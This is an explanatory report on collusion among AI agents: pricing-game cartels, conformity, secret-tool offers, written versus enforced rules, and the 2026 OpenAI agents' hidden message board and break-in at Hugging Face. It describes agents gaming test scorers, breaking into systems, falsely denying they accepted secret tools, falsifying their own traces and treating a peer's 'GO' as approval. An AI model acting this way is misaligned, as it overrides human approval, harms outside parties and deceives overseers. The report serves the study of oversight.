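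In the other version, Anthropic removed every direct channel. The agents could still see a public board that listed everyone's prices, and they used it to match one another to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because competition also pushes sellers of the same product towards the same price. If eight agents with a wholesale price of 10 all charge 10.01, customers are getting a good deal, which they would not be if all eight charged 18. Anthropic does not report the price levels for this version, which model the agents ran on, or how many runs there were.

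The experiments by Fish's and Keppo's teams make collusion plausible, since their agents could not exchange messages either and still kept prices up. But in Keppo's tests the effect nearly disappeared with five sellers, so it matters whether Anthropic's silent agents colluded when there were eight of them or only when there were three. If they did collude, a monitor that reads only messages would have missed it, even though it would have caught the collusion in the first version, where the agents could send messages.

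### Copies of one model

Agents can also coordinate because they are similar, even without a reward or a history. Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance" because they often do the same thing where people would do many different things. Agents can differ only in their model, the software around it and the text it has been given. When these are the same or nearly the same, the agents tend to make the same choices, even when they have a great many options.

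Anthropic's clearest case comes from an experiment in which agents built a computer game together. In an early version, 30 agents on the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them each created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several of them in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could have talked to each other and divided up the possibilities.

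Matching choices do not always benefit the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do well if they all cooperate but each can gain by betraying the others, Anthropic's agents all betrayed one another at the same time and earned less. In another test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they flooded it with automatic requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million job requests. Like the runaway textbook prices on Amazon, both cases are unintended coordination but not collusion.

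At the hospital, this similarity would weaken the pharmacy agent's check on the doctor agent. Suppose the doctor agent treats replacing two 5 mg tablets with one 10 mg tablet as a stock matter. A pharmacy agent running on the same model will probably agree. The two agents have different instructions and see different records, so they should match less often than Anthropic's 30 agents did. Anthropic also expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude.

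Buying agents from different places may not be enough to stop the hospital's agents from coordinating, because pricing experiments give conflicting results on how different the agents must be. Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one and still got prices 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as with two equal models. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. When they paired a language model with a Q-learning program, prices were only 2% or 8% above that level, depending on whether the program was still learning. But Fish and colleagues report that their results hold even when firms use different kinds of pricing agent. A different kind of program may therefore give the hospital an independent second opinion, though a smaller model probably won't.

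### Agreement on an arbitrary choice

Agents can also start out different and become alike by watching each other. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) describes an experiment in which large groups of agents agreed on a meaningless choice. The experiment comes from *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2026. The models used date from 2023 and 2024 and are now well out of date.

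Half the agents in a group start with one meaningless letter, such as *k*, and half with another, such as *z*. The program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it a list of the other agents' current choices, and asks which letter it wants to support. The agents have no memory of earlier turns, get no reward for agreeing, and are never told to follow the majority.

Most models followed it anyway, and nearly all of them fitted the same curve. Let *m* be the lead of the first option, which is the number of agents for it minus the number against, divided by the size of the group. The probability that the next agent picks the first option is then

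P(*m*) = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model leans towards the more popular option. If β is 0, the agent tosses a coin. If β is 3.75, a value that matches GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour well, and the group is split 60 to 40, the next agent joins the larger side about 82% of the time. This makes the lead bigger, which makes the agent after that more likely to join as well.

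Physicists use the same equation for a magnet, where atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. When β is below 1, random switching wipes out any lead. When β is above 1, a lasting majority forms, but for everyone to agree within a reasonable time, β has to be at least about half the natural logarithm of the group's size. That is roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Since β usually falls as groups grow, each model has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. There is fairly little evidence for the headline figure of 1,000. GPT-4 Turbo had a single run at that size, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, De Marzo and colleagues infer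 agreement from a measured β still well above the threshold. The general pattern is much better supported, with results from ten models and many group sizes.

It is unclear why large groups fail to coordinate. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit on group size to perception. A model can easily detect a majority of 75 to 25 in a group of any size, but a narrow lead gets harder to detect as the list grows. De Marzo's team had found that models counted items in longer lists without much loss of accuracy, and thought that the social setting of the question was responsible. If perception is the problem, better models should raise the limit, and today's models are much better than those in the experiment.

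Agents can also develop a convention without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), 24 agents met in random pairs, and a meeting succeeded if both picked the same name from a list of ten. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings. For every model except the weakest, the whole group was using one name within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agreed at a similar speed.

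De Marzo told Öz that groups of individually aligned agents can settle into "stable, collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". This claim goes further than the experiment, in which neither option was better than the other. The team used meaningless letters as options because models choosing between "yes" and "no" preferred "yes" so strongly that shuffling the labels could not remove the preference. These agents were not judging prescriptions, and an agent with a patient's record might behave quite differently. But approval questions are usually yes-or-no questions, so it would be sensible to check for this preference before letting agents answer them.

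In an Anthropic test that was closer to a real decision, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that showed why it was wrong was known to only one agent. After discussion, groups running on the model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The hospital agents could make the same mistake if one of them knows that a patient tolerates only small doses and the others see nothing wrong with the order.

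### What agents leave for others to read

In all of these experiments, agents affected each other through something they could all see, which did not have to be a message. The public price board in Anthropic's game was there to inform customers, but it also showed every agent what the others had just charged, and that was enough for them to match prices. Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy. Their usual example is termites, which build large nests because each one responds to what others have already built.

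Written records also let an arrangement outlast the agent that started it. In Fish's experiment, each round was a fresh call to the model, which remembered nothing of the round before. Only the price history and a file of notes carried over. The instructions described the notes as the work of a previous copy of the agent. An agent that reads "avoid undercutting" in such a file can follow the advice without having been through the price war that prompted it.

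The hospital's records could work in the same way. The doctor agent might add a note to an order: "10 mg once daily accepted in place of 5 mg twice daily, no query from pharmacy." The next day, another instance of the agent looks for similar cases, finds the note and makes the same change for a different patient. A month later there are forty such notes, and they look like an established practice, although no clinician approved it. Every note is true and none is hidden, so a search for lies or secret messages would find nothing.

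Agents have also found places to write that nobody meant them to use. In July 2026, 1,206 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages within a week, according to *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026). *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a less severe case, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German message board when they were supposed to be retrieving information from the web.

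A developer can close a message board more easily than they can separate agents that need the same records to do their work. A pharmacy agent, for example, cannot dispense an order it isn't allowed to read.

### Do pricing games reward collusion by design?

A sceptic could say that this pricing research proves very little. The agents set high prices after being told to earn as much as they can and playing hundreds of rounds of a game in which high prices earn the most. The models were probably also trained on textbooks about cartels, as Keppo and colleagues acknowledge. A person given the same instructions might also set high prices, and nobody would consider that a surprising failure of judgement.

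This is right about the incentives, but incentives are not enough to produce the result. Bichler and colleagues let seven conventional learning programs play each other in the winner-takes-all game from the derivation above. High prices would have paid both sides better there as well. Yet after ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve one particular algorithm, called UCB, had ended up near cost. (Two copies of UCB kept their prices near the ceiling.)

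Language model agents behaved differently in the same pricing game depending on how the researchers set them up. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and chose a spread of prices for the next 25 rounds at a time moved towards the competitive price when they played against agents of the same type. The payoffs were the same in both setups. Bichler's team warns that an auditor who looks only at the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause.

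Colluding to bypass approval can also be easier than colluding on prices. A seller in a cartel is always tempted to cheat, but if the hospital scores its agents only on speed, the pharmacy agent is not, because it immediately loses points when it sends an order back for a signature. The condition on δ then no longer applies, and the arrangement can last even if neither agent gives any weight to the future.

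The hospital could create a temptation by rewarding an agent that reports an improper amendment. Say the pharmacy agent earns *s* points a round while the arrangement lasts, *r* points in the round when it reports the doctor agent, and *b* points in every round after that, when orders wait for signatures again. By the same reasoning as before, the arrangement holds if

δ ≥ (*r* − *s*) / (*r* − *b*).

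With *s* = 10, *b* = 4 and *r* = 16, the weight on the next round must be at least 0.5. With *r* = 40, it must be at least 0.83. Setting *s* = Π/*n*, *r* = Π and *b* = 0 gives the condition for sellers. This assumes agents respond to points roughly as the theory predicts. Keppo's results support this assumption for prices, but there is no comparable test for approvals. A large reward for reports might also just produce false reports.

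Another Anthropic experiment involved no pricing and came closer to a decision that belongs to people. Three agents on the same model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. They soon took each other for saboteurs and began locking one another out. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict in notes and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents settled the matter themselves by holding a speed contest between the languages, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and had reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

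## Do agents join in when offered a chance to collude, and do rules stop them?

In the pricing games, agents either arrived at high prices through repeated play or proposed price floors to each other, without anyone offering them a way to collude. An agent can also receive an invitation to collude, from another agent or from someone who gives it a new tool, and whether it accepts is evidence of its willingness. Other experiments test ability instead. The Colosseum audit, for instance, gives agents a secret channel and measures what they do with it.

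### Offering agents a secret advantage

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether agents were willing to collude in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim what they are, and the next player may accuse them of bluffing. Whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples from an orchard that stops producing if nobody cleans the river, and they can freeze a neighbour for a few turns.

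An agent gets an offer of one of two tools. One is a private channel to another player. The other gives the pair secret hints on how to play, such as never to challenge each other. The offer works as follows:

1. The agent accepts or refuses.
2. If it accepts, it picks a partner.
3. The partner gets an invitation, which it can accept or refuse.
4. The tool starts working only if both have accepted, and the other two players do not learn about it.

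The basic offer openly describes the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. There is no penalty for refusing.

Zeng and Rudzicz made each offer 500 times to each of four small models and 100 times to each of eight larger ones. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer.

The agents had instructions to survive and score as many points as possible, which may have pushed them to accept. When the researchers removed these instructions, eight of the ten models that had accepted barely changed. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 24%, but GPT-4.1 still always accepted the private channel and DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 68% of the time.

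The offer came from the game's designer, so an agent might reasonably have treated the tool as part of the game. When Zeng and Rudzicz left the designer out, most models accepted as often as before, although GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell to 52% and that of the small model Qwen2.5-7B fell to zero. It was still a game about bluffing, though, and nobody outside it lost anything. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that if an agent accepts an openly unfair offer here, there is little assurance that it would refuse one with real victims. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the agent would accept one.

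### The same tool in neutral words

The researchers then rewrote the offer. The neutral version still described a private tool for two players, but it did not call the tool unfair or mention fighting the others. Both models that had refused now often accepted. In an appendix, Zeng and Rudzicz repeated the test on four newer models, with 50 trials for each combination:

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral |
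|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

All four newer models always accepted the channel when the offer described it in neutral words. When the offer called it unfair, Claude Opus 5 still always accepted it, but the other three mostly refused. A developer who tested only the "unfair" wording would underestimate how often those three accept a neutrally worded offer.

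Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused every time when the researchers removed only the word "unfair" or only the mention of the designer from the offer. It accepted only when they removed all the warning signs together. Zeng and Rudzicz think a model refuses once an offer contains enough obvious signs of harm. If so, the model isn't weighing what the tool would do to the other players.

Another explanation is that the neutral offer gives the agent less information about whether the tool is harmful. A private channel between two card players is not obviously wrong, and many games allow alliances. Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether the two models accept anything described in neutral words by offering them two similar tools that were open to all players. Qwen2.5-72B refused both, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted one 37% of the time and never accepted the other. So the models did not accept everything,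 but this does not show that they understood the harm in the private tools. It is also odd that they preferred the private tools to the fair ones.

Either way, the result matters for human approval because a real proposal to collude probably won't come with a warning. The pharmacy agent might write to the doctor agent, "I can flag low stock early so that urgent orders aren't held up," without mentioning that the plan gets around the clinician. A test of the doctor agent should therefore include proposals that sound helpful.

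The newer models also reacted to whether someone might be watching. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the unfair hints 36% of the time when told that an outside evaluator could see its decision, and 68% of the time when the prompt did not mention an evaluator. Claude Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, including one who could not see the decision.

Some agents later falsely denied accepting the secret tools. This happened 72 times in 456 follow-up trials, nearly always when the observer could see only the agent's own report. In that situation, Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time and Claude Opus 5 never did. Claude Sonnet 5 also often denied accepting the fair tools, so its denials are not good evidence that it was hiding something it considered wrong. Still, the false denials are a good reason to check the system's records instead of asking an agent what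 it accepted.

### When one agent refuses

Because a tool needs two willing agents, a single refuser can block many alliances. Let *a* be the chance that the first agent accepts the offer, *c*ⱼ the chance that it then picks player *j*, and *b*ⱼ the chance that *j* accepts the invitation. The chance that the tool starts working is

*a* × (*c*₁*b*₁ + *c*₂*b*₂ + *c*₃*b*₃).

GPT-4.1 always accepted the hints, but it picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude refused every invitation. Its other partners always accepted, which gives a success rate of 3%. DeepSeek-R1 also preferred Claude and succeeded only 5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always picked GPT-4.1 and succeeded 97% of the time. All three were about equally willing to collude, so their success rates differed because they chose different partners.

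This is separation of duties working as intended. If only the pharmacy agent can dispense, its refusal is enough to stop the doctor agent's plan. However, an agent in this experiment could invite only one partner per offer. If GPT-4.1 could have asked again after Claude refused, it would probably have found a willing partner among the other two. A refusal stops a plan only when the plan needs the agent that refuses. Refusal also can't prevent tacit collusion, because no agent makes a proposal that another could refuse.

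Zeng and Rudzicz had four small open-weight models continue playing with the tools. In Liar's Bar, agents with a private channel challenged 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. About three quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. The hints described this tactic explicitly, but the pairs with the channel worked it out in their messages, after an offer that mentioned fighting the other players. In Cleanup, the channel did not raise the pair's scores, but the other two players' average fell from 5.5 to 0.3.

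These results come from three series of games per condition. The newer models were willing to collude but did not go on to play with the tools, and the models that did play were small and old. Stronger models would probably be at least as good at using a private channel, but this experiment does not measure that.

### A written ban and an enforced one

The simplest remedy for collusion is to tell agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with an enforced rule in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by an agent, can make the same two products. The agents cannot message each other, but they can collude by dividing the market, with each firm making one product and leaving the other to its rival.

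An earlier experiment, which the team set out to replicate, shows why this is attractive. There the price of each product was 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total quantity on sale. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheap product of one was the expensive product of the other. Working through the model gives these profits for one firm in one round:

- **Both firms compete in both products:** each makes about 47 units of its cheap product and 27 of the other, the price is about 63, and each earns about 1,444.
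- **They divide the market:** each makes 60 units of its cheap product, the price is 70, and each earns 1,800.
- **One firm breaks the arrangement:** it also makes 20 units of its rival's product and earns 2,000 in that round.

By the same condition as for the price cartel, dividing the market can last even if the weight on the next round is as low as (2,000 − 1,800) / (2,000 − 1,444), or 0.36.

The team ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. With no rule, the agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit and try many strategies, with no mention of collusion. With the written ban, the prompt also prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. It included a warning that someone might monitor their decisions, but nothing happened to a firm that broke the ban.

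Under the enforced rule, an ordinary program checked the quantities each round. It could issue a warning, then take 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit, and finally suspend the firm from the market. Every round, each agent read a notice that gave its current status and advice on how to return to good standing.

The team scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with ordinary competition.

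| Models running the two firms | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
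| **All runs** | **3.10** | **3.02** | **1.82** |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | **50%** | **44%** | **6%** |

On average, the written ban made almost no difference, and the enforced rule made a large one. But the ban seems to have helped with Grok-4 Fast and made things worse with GPT-5 Mini. Each of these scores comes from only 15 runs, and single runs differed by about one point, so some of this could be chance. Pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model, which is another reason not to rely on buying agents from different companies.

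### What the penalties add

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a simple condition. Let Δπ be the extra profit a firm earns from colluding, *p* the chance that the program catches it, and *S* what it then expects to lose. Colluding stops paying when

*pS* ≥ Δπ.

With the profits above, Δπ is 1,800 − 1,444 = 356. If *S* were a single fine of 35% of the colluding profit, or 630, the program would have to catch the firm at least 57% of the time to deter collusion. If the fine were 100% of that profit, catching the firm 20% of the time would be enough. A written ban with no penalty has *S* = 0, so an agent that cares only about profit would ignore it, however closely someone watches. The ban might work on an agent that follows rules for their own sake, which this formula does not cover.

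The agents in the experiment kept breaking the rule. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. A hospital that wanted similar results would have to keep checking its agents for as long as they were running.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices told the agents to diversify across products, which lowers the score. Agents under the enforced rule therefore had specific, repeated advice, while those under the written ban had a general prohibition. A fourth condition, with the notices but no fines, would have helped to separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the program's settings in trial runs that aimed to reduce severe collusion, though they fixed them before the runs they report. They also warn that agents might learn to satisfy the thresholds without really competing.

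The score has a weakness, because it measures patterns of production but not the reasons for them. A firm that makes only its cheap product because that seems the obvious way to earn money scores the same as a firm that avoids making its rival's product in return for the same favour. The first firm might not think a ban on market division applies to it.

### Do written rules fail outside markets?

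The secret-tools experiment suggests that wording alone can sometimes make agents much less likely to accept an offer to collude. When Zeng and Rudzicz added an explicit ethical concern about using the tool to the offer, acceptance among the eight larger models fell to between 0% and 16%, although six of them had accepted nearly every time without it. Three of the four small models still accepted more than half the time. When the offer also warned of possible penalties, their acceptance fell further, to between 33% and 65%.

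These agents may have behaved differently from those in the Cournot market partly because they faced a single decision with the ethical problem stated next to it. An agent in the market reads a ban and then makes many small decisions about quantities, none of which clearly breaks it. Approval rules can cover either a single act or a pattern. An agent can recognise the act forbidden by "Do not dispense an order without a clinician's signature". But "Do not let amendments become a way of avoiding signatures" applies to a pattern over months, which an agent that sees one order at a time may never notice. If this explanation is right, written rules should work better against single acts than against patterns, though no experiment here tests that directly.

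*AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports on eight simulations from September 2026 in which the company Emergence AI tested how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. The study concluded that agents can easily team up to get around safety restrictions and escape the limits on them.

That finding is about ability, and it would show willingness only if the agents had teamed up under ordinary instructions. Many cybersecurity tests ask a model to break into or out of something, so an agent that succeeds has done what it was asked to do. Eight simulations are also few, given how much groups of agents can vary from one run to the next under identical rules.

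An earlier experiment by the company is more informative about written rules. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* describes a platform for studying agents over long periods. In the first season, ten agents lived in a simulated town for up to 15 days. The town had a constitution, a police station and a tool for reporting crimes, but reports had no effect and nobody punished anyone. Under these written but unenforced rules, the results depended heavily on the model. Angelo's earlier article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026), gives a headline figure of 180 crimes for the town of Grok agents, who were all dead within four days. The Claude town had the same constitution and was the safest.

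Each model had only one town, so the exact figures don't mean much, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The gap counts against any general claim that written rules do nothing, but it doesn't show that the constitution kept the Claude agents orderly, because every town had one. According to the news site Verdict, the company concluded that safeguards inside the models are not enough.

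### Blocking an action instead of punishing it

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the simulated town and added enforcement. They ran 79 simulations, using only Grok agents because the Grok town had been the most violent. All three designed parts of CoordX, the system they were testing, but they registered their plans in advance and published their code and data.

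Keeping a signed record of every action did not reduce crime when nothing used the record. In 18 runs where the software blocked crimes before they took effect, it refused 341 attempts and no crime succeeded.

Punishment was less successful. The software could prove 92% of agents' crime reports using the signed record, compared with 42% using witnesses alone. Crime was lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs. But punishing an agent did not change what it did next. In one study, the median time from a punishment to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Offenders also retaliated against the agents that had reported them.

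This seems to contradict the Cournot result, where fines worked. Those fines may have worked because they reduced the number the firms were told to maximise. In the town, by contrast, a single agent committed at least 86% of the crimes. Its prompt had set it up to offend, and punishment did not change the prompt. If the hospital scores its agents on completed orders, a penalty that doesn't lower that score might have as little effect. The evidence is thin, since it comes mostly from one badly behaved character on one model.

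Whether the software blocks crimes depends on who runs it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them host the central checks. When that host cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. Neither happened in ten runs in which every organisation checked the shared record itself.

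Blocking also works only for actions that a program can recognise. A CoordX rule can check which agent used which tool and how many times, but not whether a message is misleading, so a false shortage report would still get through.

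## What happened when OpenAI's agents began working together in 2026?

In the experiments so far, researchers built the setting in which agents might collude, and often the communication channel as well. Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI made their own channel by turning a shared internal service into a message board. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately and, for many tasks, without internet access. About 700 of them later took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

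OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, at greater length, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Three outsiders also investigated: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on the week of the break-in. Both accounts came out on 26 August. They are not fully independent, because OpenAI drew on the outsiders' findings, and the outsiders did not check OpenAI's claims.

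### From one note to a message board

The first note dates from 12 May. During a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file, so it left a message in the shared service asking anyone who found the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own.

OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to the service so that they could install software. The same login let them leave files for each other, so they did not have to break into anything. This is the gap Kanchi describes between what software allows and what someone has assigned.

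By 26 May, agents had reached the internet in runs where they were not supposed to, partly by using information from the board. A month later, agents working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software, gained administrator control of the service. Their heavy use of the service caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the board, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

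Agents had a new board by the next evening. The agent that started it had concluded that nobody could solve its task in the intended way. It noticed that many other agents were using the same service, and it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to hand in a "flag", a piece of data that is supposed to prove it got into the target program. Agents on the board soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper, which led them to believe that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they spent the following days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate.

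OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the agents could have passed without the break-in by submitting the flags they already had.

They hoped Hugging Face would hold clues about the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Agents broke in the next day, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

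Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, Wijk and colleagues found that 97 showed an interest in how the scorer worked and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Most of these agents seem to have been interested in both, though OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The numbers are rough because the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

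Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process ended these runs, but they do not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced a break-in on 16 July.

By then, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. They could read 956 secrets stored there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 19 July, a different model in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to make itself an administrator. As with the notes in the hospital's records, the agents did not need to be running at the same time, because later agents could use what earlier ones had left.

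OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

### How the outsiders investigated

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the team valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information and limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. They report that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

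The team had two main sources. One was a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. When reassembled, the entries made up about 63,000 messages, 6,000 files and some items the team could not classify, for a total of more than 70,000. The other source was a set of about 1,300 traces, each from a single agent. To check how complete this set was, the team picked 100 messages at random, tried to identify who wrote them, and matched 99 to an agent in the set.

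That check mattered because the roughly 285 traces they had on their second visit covered only about 30% of the activity. They got the rest on the third visit, and only then learned that agents had falsified parts of their own traces.

The investigation's main weakness is that the traces were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and the rest ran on an internal research model. The reading agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time, and they often sided with the agent they were reviewing. The team could not rule out that the reading agents had lied. Having a pharmacy agent check a doctor agent that runs on the same model creates the same problem.

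The message counts come from simple text searches, so they are fairly reliable. The figure of 700 attackers and most of what follows about the agents' motives and doubts depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading.

### Who did what

The agent that started the July board was running low on its budget, the amount of work it could still do before its run ended. It gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer, which called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a redaction), became the main organiser of the cheating projects. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

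In the Hugging Face attack, other coordinators sorted agents into "lanes". Some agents looked for credentials, some looked for weaknesses, and others kept shared tools running.

The agents also developed rules. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a plan, and an "owner" was responsible for a piece of work. In one case, a file vanished from the shared service and its owner did not answer. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for any veto, and put up its own copy when none came. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

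The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when nobody did. Other agents complained that their HOLDs and requests to pause were being ignored.

On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered something. After that, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. They sent 429 signed messages before the end of the day. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature would have shown only which agent sent the message, and no agent on the board had the right to approve an attack on another company.

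### Agents that risked their own tasks

The agents learned some things through experiments that could end the run of the agent doing them. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. One agent agreed to a test that might crash its run, announced it, and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to try the test.

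Another agent promised to do a risky test and then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer urged it to keep its word, saying the result "saves hundreds". In its chain of thought, the agent mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away the rest of its budget, but it seems to have gone ahead. But one agent that had invented a type of experiment removed its own version minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn.

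Many volunteers thought they had nothing to lose because they had already seen their flag by improper means and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. They were wrong, so some of them probably gave up a pass they could have had.

The theory of repeated contact does not easily explain this. An agent about to finish, like a seller in a known last round, has no selfish reason to help anyone. Yet many agents helped at that point, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents benefiting from the others' work without contributing. Rewarding agents that report the others, as competition authorities do with cartel members, may therefore work poorly when agents help each other to their own disadvantage.

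### Taking a peer's "GO" as approval

OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote in its chain of thought, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead.

The pharmacy agent in the hospital example made a similar mistake when it took a copied mark for a signature, but it had no reason to suspect anything. The agent in this case had already worked out that the action was unauthorised, and changed its mind on the word of a peer.

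Agents sometimes even took silence as permission. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that the board had not prohibited using them and concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to.

The same habit could also hold agents back. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but was unsure whether this would be proper and asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. The veto apparently came from the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials the day before the break-in. So before some serious steps, agents did seek approval from each other rather than from humans.

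### Did any agent tell a person?

Many agents knew they were doing something their task did not allow. In a sample of 10 to 30 traces, the investigators found no agent that considered the attack on Hugging Face part of its job. One described the attack as outside the intended scope and then gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it".

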